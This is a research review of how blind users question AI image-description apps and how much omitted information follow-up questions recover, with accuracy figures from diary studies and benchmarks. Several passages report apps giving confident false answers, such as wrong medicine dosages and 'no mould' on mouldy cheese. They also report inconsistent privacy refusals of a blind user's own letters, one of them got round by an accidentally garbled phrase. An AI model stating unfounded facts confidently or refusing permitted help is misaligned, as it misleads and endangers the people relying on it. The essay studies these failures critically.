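The example is skewed, because the two facts the user has no cue to ask about are among the most important. In most kitchens, the thing nobody would think to ask about is a tea towel. A photo contains an enormous number of such details, and a user is better off if the description omits nearly all of them. But the user has no more reason to ask about the few that matter than about the tea towel.

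She could also tell the app what she is about to do: "I'm going to walk in barefoot and make coffee." She can say this without knowing what the description left out. It gives the model reason to mention the glass, the note and the coffee machine, and perhaps the burner as well. This would probably bring up more of the facts that matter to her than anything else she could say. But it depends on the model working out that coffee needs water, and it is less useful when the user has no definite purpose, as when someone looking at a friend's holiday photo may just want to know what is there.

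### What blind users report

Blind people do report that some descriptions leave too much out. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, the diary study with one-sentence first descriptions, a participant wrote: "It just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!" She expected more information and resented having to get it piece by piece.

The blind and low-vision researchers in *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026) were confused when AI answers about papers left out details in a way that felt arbitrary. They wanted to recover details of figures that the main text didn't include, and one wanted to establish "common ground" with sighted collaborators. Readers of a paper have unusually good cues about what to ask, because a figure normally has a caption and the text discusses it. Few personal photos come with comparable cues.

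A participant in *Unseen City Canvases* wanted descriptions of public art to mention whether people may touch it. Otherwise, the participant said, "I'm not going to know what I'm allowed to touch". This participant knew which fact was missing. Without it, a cautious visitor may not touch a sculpture that was made to be touched.

These complaints can only concern gaps that people noticed. *An Answer-Shaped Object*, an AppleVis essay by a blind author who has worked in assistive technology for four decades, helps explain why others stay hidden. The author considers a blind person who asks a model what the view from the Eiffel Tower looks like. This person can't compare the answer with the view, so the comparison is "between the answer and nothing at all". The author is defending the usefulness of such answers, and almost any description is better than nothing. But a person making that comparison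 can't tell what the description leaves out.

Researchers could look for gaps people don't notice by showing them the picture after they have judged its description. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) used this procedure with sighted participants, who read a Wikipedia article and an image description, rated the description, then saw the image and rated the description again. A similar study could also ask participants, before they see the image, what they would want to ask about it. Comparing those questions with what they later wished they had known would show how much they had no reason to ask about. Sighted participants would be an imperfect stand-in for blind users, who may ask different questions.

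### "Is there anything else I should know?"

The best reply to the objection is that users can ask a general question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", without suspecting anything about the glass or the floor. The question takes a few seconds to ask and works for any picture. If users asked it every time, the lack of cues would matter much less.

People don't seem to ask general questions often. In *Unseen City Canvases*, nine of roughly 150 questions just asked for more, as in "tell me more". General questions were also rare in TweetTalk, an earlier study of conversations about pictures on Twitter. This is what we would expect from the experiments on missing information. Someone can ask a general question without knowing what is missing, but they have to think that something might be, and people who feel adequately informed have little reason to think so.

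When the readers in the school experiment were asked how curious they would be to read a second article, those who answered averaged 70 out of 100. Expressing curiosity on a questionnaire takes no effort, but the result suggests that people who don't ask for more would often accept it if someone offered it.

A user could ask the general question about every photo, which would remove the need to suspect an omission but add listening time. Suppose each answer takes 18 seconds to hear, one photo in 30 hides something important, and the answer includes it half the time. The user would then ask the question 60 times, and listen for 18 minutes, for each important fact recovered, on average. That time is well spent if the fact is broken glass, but not if it is the colour of a cushion. It makes more sense to ask only about unfamiliar rooms or photos the user is about to act on.

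The larger weakness is that the system again decides what matters. A second attempt can still help, because the model has its first description to work from and is likely to add details it hasn't mentioned. But if it adds two of the six missing facts at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the glass is among them. The chance is lower if the model again treats the glass as minor.

Those reasons may have little to do with what blind people need. Developers often rely on sighted crowd workers to decide what counts as a correct description, and *Cripping AI* cites research showing that most of these workers don't know what information blind people want. It also cites evidence that AI systems often miss crucial information such as nutrition labels. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tries to remedy this by showing the model questions that earlier users asked about similar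 pictures.

Telling a model to be useful to blind people may not be enough. The developers of the research app VisionPal instructed its model to leave out anything obvious to a blind person and to provide information "very likely useful" to one. This amounted to asking the general question in advance for every user, yet one participant still complained that getting information was like pulling teeth. Much of the problem was probably due to the one-sentence limit, which the researchers imposed to encourage questions.

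A general question can even make matters worse. If there is glass on the floor and the model replies that there is nothing else of note, the user will reasonably give that assurance more weight than the lack of any mention of glass in the description. The user is then less likely to ask whether there is any.

One compromise is to ask broad questions about particular parts of the picture, such as "What is on the floor?", "Is there any writing?" or "Who else is there?" These don't require the user to suspect anything specific, and they leave the model less room to choose what to describe. A blind neuroscientist in the study of scientific papers described a routine of this kind for figures. He first asks for an interpretation, then asks what the image looks like, and uses the second answer to correct his mental picture.

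Sanbonmatsu and colleagues offer some indirect support for such checklists, because seeing a full list of features made people in their third experiment take account of what they hadn't been told. In that experiment, 98 business students read three favourable points about a car, then gave each of its features a share of importance, adding up to 100%. Students whose list contained only those three features and "all other attributes" gave the three 81% of the total. Students with a list of nine features gave the same three 35%, and afterwards rated the car lower, at 0.31 against 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4.

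However, the researchers wrote that list, whereas a user has to remember one. The first description may make this harder, because hearing part of a set can interfere with recalling the rest. The app could suggest questions, but then its developers or the model would choose the topics. Users could instead prepare their own list, but it would cover only the kinds of things that have mattered to them before. For example, the woman in her brother's kitchen will ask about the floor if she has stepped on something before.

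## How much of what was left out does questioning recover?

To measure recovery, a researcher lists the facts in a picture that would matter to the user and crosses out those the first description gave. After the user has asked questions, the researcher checks how many of the remaining facts the user correctly knows:

recovery share = omitted facts the user knows at the end ÷ all omitted facts

In the kitchen example, the description left out six facts that mattered to the woman making coffee. If she asked about the pot, the burner, the coffee machine and the fridge and got correct answers, her recovery share would be four out of six, or 67%.

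That figure overstates how well questioning worked, because she could still step on the broken glass. Weighting the facts by importance corrects for this. If the glass counts for 10 points, the burner and the note about the water for 5 each, the coffee machine for 2, and the soup and the fridge for 1 each, she has recovered 9 points out of 24, or 38%. These weights are invented, and choosing real ones would take judgment, but so does deciding to count every fact equally.

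A fair test also needs a comparison group that hears the first description and asks nothing, because people can guess some facts, such as that a pot on a stove has food in it. Researchers need to count false beliefs separately, since a user who gains four true beliefs and two false ones may be worse off than one who gains none. They also have to test the user rather than read the transcript, because a correct answer doesn't recover any missing information if the user forgets or doesn't believe it.

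Ratings of satisfaction or confidence are much easier to collect, but they can't replace the count because, like the success rates in the Be My AI diary, they leave out gaps that users never notice. The woman in the kitchen could get four good answers and feel more confident without learning anything more about the floor.

### TweetTalk: 255 conversations about unseen pictures

The most direct test of questioning is in *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text* (2017), by Salisbury, Kamar and Morris. They built TweetTalk, a chat tool that paired two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to discuss a picture from Twitter. Both read the tweet, but only one saw the picture. The other asked questions about it and then wrote a description. The worker who saw the picture was told to answer the questions without giving a full description, so the asker learned little beyond what they asked about.

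The researchers used 85 tweets and ran three conversations about each. One began with no caption, one with a caption generated by Microsoft's CaptionBot, and one with an automatic caption that another worker had corrected while looking at the picture. The 235 workers who took part were presumably sighted. Conversations took eight minutes on average.

People who had not taken part then rated how helpful each text would be to visually impaired people, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated each text once before seeing the picture and again afterwards.

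| Text | Rating before seeing the picture | Rating after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic caption | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Corrected caption | 3.63 | 3.74 |
| Description after a conversation with no caption | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Description after a conversation starting from the automatic caption | 3.92 | 3.64 |
| Description after a conversation starting from the corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 |
| Description written from answers to eight standard questions | 3.42 | 4.10 |

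Conversation raised the automatic caption's score from 1.85 to 3.64 in ratings given after the picture was in view. But a caption that a person had already corrected scored 3.74 on its own and 3.83 after a conversation, a difference too small to be reliable. The correction cost five cents, and the conversation cost up to 95 cents.

This comparison is the study's most informative one about omissions because the corrected captions were presumably mostly accurate, leaving the askers mainly with gaps to fill. The outsiders' ratings suggest they filled few that mattered. Descriptions written from eight standard questions scored higher, at 4.10, so there was room to do better.

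The askers may have learned more than they wrote down. To check this, Salisbury and colleagues showed other raters the conversation together with the description, and found that the conversation added no value. The askers rated their own descriptions at about 4 regardless of what they had started from, even after seeing the picture. The researchers attributed this to people rating their own work highly.

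The outsiders' ratings show how badly people judge a description when they can't check it against the picture. Before they saw the pictures, they preferred the descriptions that had started from the automatic caption and rated the eight-question descriptions below those from every conversation. After they saw the pictures, they rated the eight-question descriptions highest. A blind user has to judge every description without seeing the picture.

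### Eight questions asked in advance

The standard questions came from the conversations. Salisbury and colleagues sorted the 429 questions that workers had asked after starting from a corrected caption. Of these, 16% were requests for more detail about something, 15% were about where the picture was taken, and 9% were about who was in it. Another 7% were checks on whether the caption was right. Only 1%, or about four, were about whether anything else in the picture was notable.

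The researchers reworded the most common questions so that a yes or no wouldn't be enough, and arrived at eight:

- Who or what are the main subjects, and what do they look like?
- Where is the scene, and what stands out in the background?
- What are the subjects doing, and what do they intend?
- What emotion does the image evoke, or do the people in it show?
- What is noteworthy about the visual style?
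- Is the tweet meant to be funny, and if so, how?
- Is this a famous or well-known image?
- Does the tweet contain a meme, and what is it about?

Three workers who could see the picture answered each question and said whether it was worth asking. If most of them thought so, the researchers kept the longest answer. A new worker, who could not see the picture, read the answers and wrote a description.

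These descriptions scored reliably higher than all the others. One explanation is that a fixed list covers facts that askers don't think to request. Someone who wants to know who is in a photo may never ask about its style or whether it is a joke. But each picture also received up to 24 answers from people who could see it, while an asker in a conversation had one helper, who was told not to volunteer a full description. The extra work may account for much of the gain.

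The researchers also wrote the questions after studying conversations about the same 85 tweets they tested them on, so the list may work less well on new pictures. It suits images on Twitter better than photos of a kitchen, because two of the eight questions concern jokes and memes and none is about hazards. An answer about the background might still mention a hazard, such as broken glass.

Salisbury and colleagues found that 9% of the questions workers asked were too specific to reuse, so no list of questions can cover everything. For example, one worker reading a tweet about tour dates asked whether an American Express card was the only way to buy tickets.

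### Can conversation undo a bad caption?

Salisbury and colleagues conclude that even free conversation with a sighted helper cannot completely undo the damage done by a wrong automatic caption. Salisbury, Kamar and Morris repeated the claim a year later in *Evaluating and Complementing Vision-to-Language Technology for People who are Blind*.

The final ratings don't suggest that bad captions did lasting harm. Once outsiders had seen the picture, they rated descriptions that had started from the automatic caption 3.64 on average, and descriptions that had started from nothing 3.65. Lasting harm should have made the first figure clearly lower. Harm in some conversations and benefit in others could have cancelled out, but the averages don't show that users would have been better off without a caption.

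The claim rests on how ratings changed when outsiders saw the picture. Descriptions that started from the automatic caption lost 0.28 points, while those that started from a corrected caption gained 0.02, a statistically reliable difference. The researchers report no such test comparing the automatic caption with no caption, where the loss was 0.05. So the bad captions may have left the descriptions no worse but made them sound more convincing than they deserved, which is still a real problem for a blind reader.

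The experiment also provides only weak evidence of how well questioning works when a description is accurate but incomplete. Many of the automatic captions were wrong about what was in the picture, and outsiders who had seen it rated them below 2, the score for "disagree". Workers given a false caption had to discover the error, which is a different task from thinking of what an accurate description might have left out.

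### Seven blind and visually impaired askers

Salisbury and colleagues repeated the procedure with seven adults who used screen readers or magnifiers, to check that sighted workers were a reasonable substitute. Each discussed three tweets, always starting from the uncorrected automatic caption. A member of the research team played the helper, because the crowdsourcing site didn't work well with screen readers.

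Outsiders rated the resulting descriptions 3.83 before seeing the picture and 3.80 afterwards. The descriptions were not reliably better or worse than the sighted workers', and the participants asked no new types of question. The rating barely dropped, perhaps because the participants were more wary of the captions than the sighted workers were, or because the researcher was a more careful helper than a paid stranger. Twenty-one conversations are too few to tell which.

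All seven enjoyed the conversations and said they would use such a service. One, given a tweet about a sunset, said he often asked people about pictures, but "it's hard to think of questions about the sunset image". He said he didn't need to hear about its beauty or colours, and that there was nothing more he needed to know.

He may well have been right, because a photo of a sunset often shows little else. But he would have said the same if the caption had left out a friend waving from the beach.

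### Questions about videos

In *NarrationBot and InfoBot*, Ihorn, Narins and colleagues (2021) tested description and questioning, separately and together, on short videos with 26 blind and low-vision people. NarrationBot automatically described the main scenes. With InfoBot, viewers could press one key to hear a description of the current moment or another to ask a question about it aloud.

Each participant watched six dog rescue videos of about five minutes, with a different combination of tools for each. For two of the videos, an experienced describer had revised NarrationBot's text. After each video, participants rated how well they could understand it on a scale from 1 to 6.

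| Narration | Without InfoBot | With InfoBot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27 | 2.65 |
| Automatic | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Automatic, revised by a person | 4.58 | 4.54 |

InfoBot raised the average by about 0.4 points when there was no narration or only automatic narration, and made no difference when a person had revised the narration. With no narration, the gain was too small to be reliable. Ihorn and colleagues do not report a test of what InfoBot added to automatic narration, so the claim that the two together worked better than automatic narration alone is based only on the averages.

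They go further in their discussion, stating that the two tools helped only when used together. Their own results contradict this, because automatic narration alone reliably improved self-rated understanding compared with no support. Revising the narration raised the average by 0.85 points, about twice as much as adding InfoBot did, although this difference was also not statistically reliable.

InfoBot did poorly partly because only 48.2% of its answers to participants' 625 questions were correct. A newer system would do much better, so these results don't show what questioning could add today.

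People using InfoBot asked for a description about 12 times per video and asked a question about eight times. The researchers think pressing a key was easier than composing a question. Participants used InfoBot about 23 times per video when the narration was automatic and about 14 times when a person had revised it, so better narration seems to have removed some of the need to ask.

However, nobody tested what the viewers knew. In one scene, NarrationBot mentioned a dog standing in water and another next to a container of food. In the revised narration, Sassy, in a pink bandana, played in a paddling pool and then ate shredded chicken. A viewer who had only the first version could follow it and rate their understanding highly without knowing which dog it was about.

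### What people ask when all they have is a caption

Research on machine questioners supplies the counts that these studies lack. It began with a large collection of human questions, *Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2016), which paired crowd workers much as TweetTalk did. The asker saw a one-line caption and, to imagine the scene better, asked ten questions of a partner who could see the picture. The first version of the dataset covers about 123,000 pictures.

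The askers tended to start with whatever the caption named. One asker, given a caption about an elephant walking away from a pool, began with "Is there only 1 elephant?" and then asked whether it was full grown and facing the camera. The asker went on to the setting and the weather, and then to broader questions such as "Are there people?" When an answer mentioned a blue fence, the asker asked about the enclosure. Questions beginning with "any", such as "any other fruits?", became more common as conversations went on.

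This order matters because real users seldom reach the later questions. In the Be My AI diary, a typical successful conversation had one user message. Someone who stops after one question has probably asked about something the description named, and never gets to the broad questions that might bring up something unexpected. Even ten questions covered only 4.55 topics on average in the 40 conversations that Das and colleagues examined closely.

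A further experiment shows that people can work out little about the parts of a picture that nobody has asked about. Participants saw a question from one of the conversations and had to pick the real answer from ten plausible ones. They ranked the right answer first 25% of the time with the question alone, 30% with the caption and the earlier part of the conversation as well, and 46% with the picture but no conversation. The caption and conversation together closed about a quarter of the gap between not seeing the picture and seeing it. Askers had no reason to request what they already knew, so the questions nearly always concerned something new. The result therefore measures how well people can infer further facts from those already recovered.

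### A questioner that is a language model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, replaced both people with AI models. ChatGPT, which received only text, generated the questions, and BLIP-2, a vision-language model, used the picture to answer them.

The first question was always a request to describe the image in detail, which BLIP-2 answered briefly. ChatGPT then wrote nine follow-up questions, one at a time, using all the earlier questions and answers. It was instructed to gather as much information as possible about the image and to avoid yes/no questions. BLIP-2 was instructed to say when it wasn't sure. At the end, ChatGPT summarised the information it had gathered in a few sentences.

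To see how much this added, Zhu and colleagues took 200 photos in which people had already labelled 1,154 objects. BLIP-2's own caption covered 383 of the objects, and ChatGPT's final summary covered 586. The researchers report this as a 53% improvement, which is correct but measures the gain against what the caption already contained. The recovery share measures it against what the caption left out:

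(586 − 383) ÷ (1,154 − 383) = 203 ÷ 771 ≈ 26%

Nine questions recovered about a quarter of the omitted objects, assuming the summary kept the ones already in the caption. That is roughly one extra object per photo, and 568 objects were still missing.

Wrong answers were part of the reason. Human reviewers judged about two-thirds of BLIP-2's answers correct on other sets of pictures. At that rate, about six of the nine answers would have been right, so errors alone don't explain a gain of only one new object. The questions seem to have been the larger obstacle. In the published examples, ChatGPT asked what a pier was made of, what colour a woman's glasses were and what expression a boy had. These questions add detail about things already under discussion, which the object count doesn't measure. The 26% therefore applies only to objects, and the share for colours, materials or expressions could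 be quite different.

Zhu and colleagues also asked crowd workers which caption gave the most information about a picture. ChatGPT's summaries got 65% of the votes, BLIP-2's captions 19% and captions written by people 16%. The vote doesn't establish how much of what matters a summary recovered, or whether all of it was true. In a separate check, reviewers judged about one summary in five incorrect.

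The ability to keep asking new questions also depended on the model. Two smaller language models given the same job produced only about two different questions out of nine, while ChatGPT almost never repeated a question.

### How much each extra question adds

Image search shows more clearly how much each question adds. In *Chatting Makes Perfect* (2023), Levy, Ben-Ari and colleagues turned the Visual Dialog conversations into a guessing game, which they describe as a way of searching for pictures by chat. The system starts with a caption of a target picture hidden among 50,000 others. A language model that can't see the target asks a question, and a person or a vision-language model looking at the target answers. The system then ranks all the pictures by how well they fit the conversation so far. It succeeds if the target appears in the top ten.

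Like a blind user, the questioner here has a short description of a picture and needs to learn enough about the rest. ChatGPT asked the questions and BLIP-2 answered them. The table below shows the results, with the last two columns calculated from the reported success rates.

| Questions answered | Targets found | Gain per question since the row above | Share of initial failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
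| 0 | 63.6% | – | – |
| 2 | 73.5% | 5.0 points | 27% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 1.6 points | 40% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 0.6 points | 49% |

The first two questions recovered more pictures than the next eight combined. This drop is partly unavoidable, because the easiest pictures are found first and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart. After ten answers, half of the pictures that could not be found from the caption alone were still missing.

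In one search, the caption mentioned only a flashing yellow traffic light, and the target image ranked 1,149th. ChatGPT then asked where the light was, what colour the house next to it was, and whether the picture showed any other object. The last question, a general one of a kind people rarely ask, revealed a boat. After these three questions, the target ranked first.

Levy and colleagues also had ChatGPT write all ten questions from the caption alone, before it saw any answers. These questions did about as well as the human questions from Visual Dialog, within half a percentage point. When ChatGPT could read each answer before asking the next question, its success rate was about two points above the human one. So most of the benefit came from having ten sensible questions, and comparatively little from adapting them to the answers, which fits the good results of TweetTalk's standard list.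 The human askers, however, had been trying to imagine a scene and didn't know that anyone would use their questions for a search.

People did better than these results suggest when another person answered their questions, overtaking ChatGPT after about five rounds. Several weaker questioners stopped making progress and repeated, on average, between two and three of their ten questions.

Levy and colleagues counted a target as found once it entered the top ten, even if later answers pushed it out again. *Memory-Augmented Query Intent Understanding for Efficient Chat-based Image Retrieval* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this score can never fall, even if the system's later rankings get worse. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore averaged it with the share of targets in the top ten at the current round.

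On conversations that a language model had rewritten, one standard search model scored 78.9 on this combined measure after five rounds and 76.5 after ten. The cumulative half of the score can't have fallen, so the current-round half must have dropped by at least 4.9 points, which means the additional answers were making the search worse. Chen and colleagues give an example from a version of their own system that couldn't recall earlier answers. After an answer placed the people in a picture at a train station, the search focused on the station and no longer reflected that there were two men. Their full system, which restores earlier details that are being lost, rose from 83.1 to 85.0 over the same rounds.

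A person listening to ten long answers might forget the early ones. A study of how much questioning recovers should therefore measure what users know at the end of the conversation instead of adding up everything they heard.

### How far machine questioners can stand in for people

Finding a photo takes much less information than knowing what is in it. A few unusual details can single out one kitchen among 50,000 photos, even if the glass on the floor isn't one of them. A system could therefore find the right photo every time and still miss the only fact that mattered to the person who took it. The search results are good evidence that later questions add less than early ones, but the percentages don't measure how much of the missing information questioning recovers.

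Machine questioners also have no need for the answers. ChatGPT treats the size of a fountain and the position of a "No Swimming Allowed" sign as equally good topics. A blind user asks for a purpose, and may recover more of the important facts with one question than ChatGPT does with nine. But ChatGPT always asks its full quota of questions, while people tend to stop early. No experiment has measured which of these differences has the larger effect.

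Newer systems change the exchange, which makes it harder to compare with a blind person's conversation. *GenIR* (2025) criticises the question-and-answer approach for redundant or misleading feedback. Its system instead generates a picture of its best guess at what the user is looking for, so the user can spot what is wrong. That works for a sighted person with a picture in mind, but it is no use to someone who can't see either image.

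In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), a language model works on a problem from a caption and can request specific visual information from a vision-language model. But the prompt for the first caption already includes the problem and an instruction to describe everything that could be relevant to it. So, unlike Be My AI, the describer is given the purpose before it starts writing.

The models in the object count are also more than three years old. A current model would probably name many of the 771 missing objects in its first description and answer questions about the rest more accurately. But the large objects that BLIP-2 skipped, such as a table or a second person, are easy to find with an ordinary question about the scene. Once the first description includes those, the remaining omissions will tend to be smaller or less expected, so even a better questioner could recover a lower share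 of them.

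## How often are the answers to follow-up questions right?

The VisionPal diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, checked how often an app correctly answered questions about photos in daily life. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people photographed whatever they wanted and asked the app about it, and the researchers then compared its answers with the photos. When a photo contained the answer, the app gave a fully correct reply 56.6% of the time. In 22.2% of cases, its reply contained something false.

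VisionPal ran on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so these percentages are out of date. The kinds of mistakes it made are more likely to persist in newer models.

### How the researchers scored the answers

The participants were aged 19 to 75, and all had used Seeing AI or Be My AI. The researchers built VisionPal to work like those apps, because commercial apps don't let outsiders collect data on their use. They kept the first description to one sentence and told participants not to make critical decisions based on VisionPal alone.

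Participants submitted 551 entries and opened a conversation in 375 of them (68.1%). They asked 626 questions, never more than seven in one conversation.

The researchers first decided whether each photo contained enough information to answer the question. In their example, a clear photo of a cat can show whether it is asleep, but not what emotion it feels. They judged 549 questions answerable.

| Reply | Questions | Share |
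|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 311 | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.8% |
| Reply that ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| No reply because of a technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

Of the 468 answers participants received, 122, or about one in four, were at least partly false. Another 81 questions got no answer. These figures exclude 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photos. Including them would lower the share of questions with a fully correct answer to just under half.

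An early analysis of the same diary gave a more favourable result. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored 80 questions from six of the participants and found 72.5% of the answers correct. But one person had asked 33 of those questions, and the scoring rules were different, so the full analysis is the better guide.

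### Colours were easier than labels

Accuracy depended heavily on what people asked.

| What the user wanted | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text or graphics read | 156 | 41%, including incomplete answers |
| An object identified | 121 | 57.9% |
| A guess confirmed or corrected | 104 | 68.3% |
| A visual feature, such as colour or size | 86 | 77.1% |

Participants asked for text more than anything else, and VisionPal did worst on these questions. About 35% of its replies contained false information, and in another 18% it abstained. It gave wrong cooking times, addresses and medicine dosages, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. These errors are hard to catch because a wrong number sounds as plausible as the right one.

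The other 82 questions asked for a general description or for the location of something. Only 21 asked for a location, and about a third of the replies to those contained false information.

These differences affect which missing details a user can expect to recover by asking. If a description leaves out a shirt's colour, one question will probably recover it. An answer about the dosage on a medicine bottle is much less reliable, and a mistake could do far more harm.

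### Why the first descriptions scored so much better

The researchers found no false details in 91.8% of the first descriptions. Another 41 contained one false detail, and four contained two or more.

This score did not count omissions as errors, so a sentence that correctly identified a piece of cheese but left out the mould on it would have received full marks.

Even when only false content is counted, 8% of descriptions had errors, compared with 22% of replies to answerable questions. One likely reason is that a description can name the large, obvious things in a photo and leave out the small print, while a reply to a question about the small print has to address it.

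The researchers suggest another cause, which the study didn't test. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this training may reward replies that sound helpful and penalise admissions of uncertainty.

The one-sentence limit probably also made the questions easier, because it left simple details for people to ask about. A longer description would often have included the colour of the shirt, so the remaining questions would have been harder. The same model could then give users more correct information overall while getting a smaller share of follow-up questions right.

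### When a false answer is worse than the omission

One participant wanted to know whether his cheese was still fresh and asked, "Is there any blue mold on the cheese?" VisionPal replied that there was no visible blue mould. A friend nearby looked at the cheese and saw some.

Before he asked, the participant knew he didn't have the answer, and he could smell the cheese, ask his friend or throw it away. The false answer gave him a reason to do none of these. Without the friend, he would have been better off if he had never asked, or if the app had told him it couldn't tell.

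Some false answers do less damage. A participant in the early analysis was setting up a machine when the app told him that its ink cartridges had braille labels. He could tell by touch that they didn't. Another asked about the order of the buttons above his plane seat and got an inaccurate answer that still helped him start to make sense of the panel. False answers are most dangerous when someone acts on them before they can check them, as with a medicine dosage.

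Participants rated VisionPal's information 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. Low trust ratings usually came from people who had discovered a mistake by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. As in the Be My AI diary, mistakes that nobody noticed would not have lowered the ratings.

An earlier experiment also found that people have trouble recognising false answers without seeing the picture. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers from GPT-4V, Google's Gemini and human experts. Sighted people who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others. Blind and low-vision raters found all three sources about equally plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. In interviews,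 they said that detail made an answer more convincing, while expressed uncertainty made them trust it less. People may therefore trust an app that admits doubt less than one that guesses confidently.

Asking a second AI model to check the answer is not yet a dependable remedy. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a single fault into good answers to questions about videos, then asked models to identify which of 12 types of fault it was. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.6% with two guesses allowed, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Missing evidence was among the hardest faults to identify, so a checker may be least useful for finding omissions.

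Noticing that an answer is worse is easier than naming its fault, but GPT-5.4 chose the good answer over the faulty one in both presentation orders only 65.4% of the time. It also preferred its own answers to the reference answers in 94.2% of comparisons, which is a bad sign for relying on a model to catch its own mistakes.

### Refusals about people and private text

An abstention should signal to the user that the photo doesn't support an answer, but VisionPal often abstained for privacy reasons, and did so inconsistently. It refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour but told two others what they themselves looked like. It refused to read one person's envelope but read another's letter in full, including details of his salary. One participant got around the restriction by accident when his request about a man came out as "Discord a man there".

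The app gave confident answers even when text was unreadable, so users couldn't tell from an answer or a refusal whether the photo was clear.

About one entry in six contained sensitive content, such as medical information, financial documents or faces. The researchers point out that blind people may find it hard to get this information privately in any other way. If an app won't read a blind person's salary letter, they may have to show it to a neighbour.

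Getting a model to abstain at the right times is difficult. Huh and colleagues tested models on 600 questions from VizWiz, including 230 that crowd workers had judged unanswerable. GPT-4V abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini on only 14%. Instructing the models to abstain when necessary raised these figures to 88% and 51%, but about 40% of GPT-4V's abstentions were then on questions the workers considered answerable.

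Human experts offered answers to 99 of the 230 questions that the workers had judged unanswerable, so the workers' judgments weren't final either. For VisionPal, the researchers also used their own judgment to decide which questions were answerable, so its accuracy figures might have been somewhat different with other reviewers.

### What this means for recovery

Suppose users ask about a share *a* of the details that the first description omits. If 56.6% of the answers are correct and users believe them, then:

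recovery share = 0.566 × *a*

If users ask about half of the omitted details, they recover about 28% of all the omitted details. With 200 omitted details, they would ask about 100 and get 57 complete and correct answers, 6 incomplete ones, 22 with false information and 15 non-answers.

Nobody has measured *a*. The VisionPal researchers recorded the questions people asked, but not all the missing details that would have mattered to them. Questions about omissions may also be easier or harder than the average question. For example, some participants were checking a guess, and the success rate was much higher for visual features than for text.

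Still, two participants show how much *a* could vary. The woman who compared getting information to "pulling teeth" opened a conversation in only 6 of her 26 entries and preferred apps that told her more without prompting. If the omissions were spread evenly across her photos, she could have asked about at most 23% of the omissions and recovered about 13%.

Another participant opened a conversation in 46 of his 49 entries. He often used the app in his art studio to learn how sighted people would see his clay pieces, asking about the size of a mug's handle or whether a piece looked "realistic". By the same calculation, he could recover up to 53%. Both figures are upper limits, because opening a conversation doesn't mean asking about everything the description left out.

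### Asking about something that isn't there

Models have improved since the diary study. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which tests models on tasks they find difficult, GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the tasks weren't questions from blind people's daily lives, so the scores don't provide a current equivalent of VisionPal's 56.6%.

Newer models still have trouble with questions based on false premises. Suppose the woman in her brother's kitchen asks, "Where is the coffee machine?", but the photo shows only a food processor. A model that answers as if there were a coffee machine may direct her to the food processor. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that the best reply denies the premise and, if possible, clears up the confusion, as in "Those aren't boots, they're black sandals."

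A sighted person looking at the photo would usually notice the mistake before asking, but a blind user often can't.

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) tested seven older open models on videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed. The models correctly answered 56% to 78% of questions about objects' attributes, but only 8% to 18% of questions about things that weren't in the video. Telling the models to express uncertainty helped only slightly, if at all, or made them express uncertainty about valid questions too.

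In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 258 photos. For each photo, they chose an object that was present and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They then asked four kinds of questions, illustrated below for a photo with a newspaper but no magazine or television.

| Example question | Correct reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
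| "Is the newspaper in the image?" | Yes | 97% |
| "Is the magazine in the image?" | No | 78% |
| "Is the television on the left or the right?" | There is no television | 73% |
| "Is the magazine on the left or the right?" | There is no magazine | 44% |

The researchers also tested five of the models included in the averages in a mode that reasons before answering. In this mode, their average accuracy on the last kind of question fell from 61% to 40%, and that of the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 75% to 37%. Wang and colleagues think longer reasoning can lead a model to treat a faint resemblance as evidence that the missing object is there.

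The test exaggerates the everyday risk, because the researchers deliberately picked the most confusable objects. It also included no GPT, Gemini or Claude models. But the results suggest that it's useful to ask whether something is there before asking where it is. That won't catch every error, since the models still wrongly reported the similar-looking object about one time in five.

Training may be part of the cause. According to *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), when every training question is about an object in the picture, models learn to accept whatever a question assumes. In a few published examples, models trained this way described oranges when the picture showed strawberries. A version of the same model trained to describe pictures rather than answer questions identified the strawberries and rejected the question's premise. These examples are encouraging but don't show how often the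 method works.

### Errors that carry over into later answers

A false answer can also affect later answers, because the software sends earlier replies back to the model with each new question.

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) call this hallucination snowballing in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. In their opening example, a visually impaired person wants to cross a street. The model gives correct advice when it gets the question alone, but wrongly tells the person to cross when the question follows a false description of the scene.

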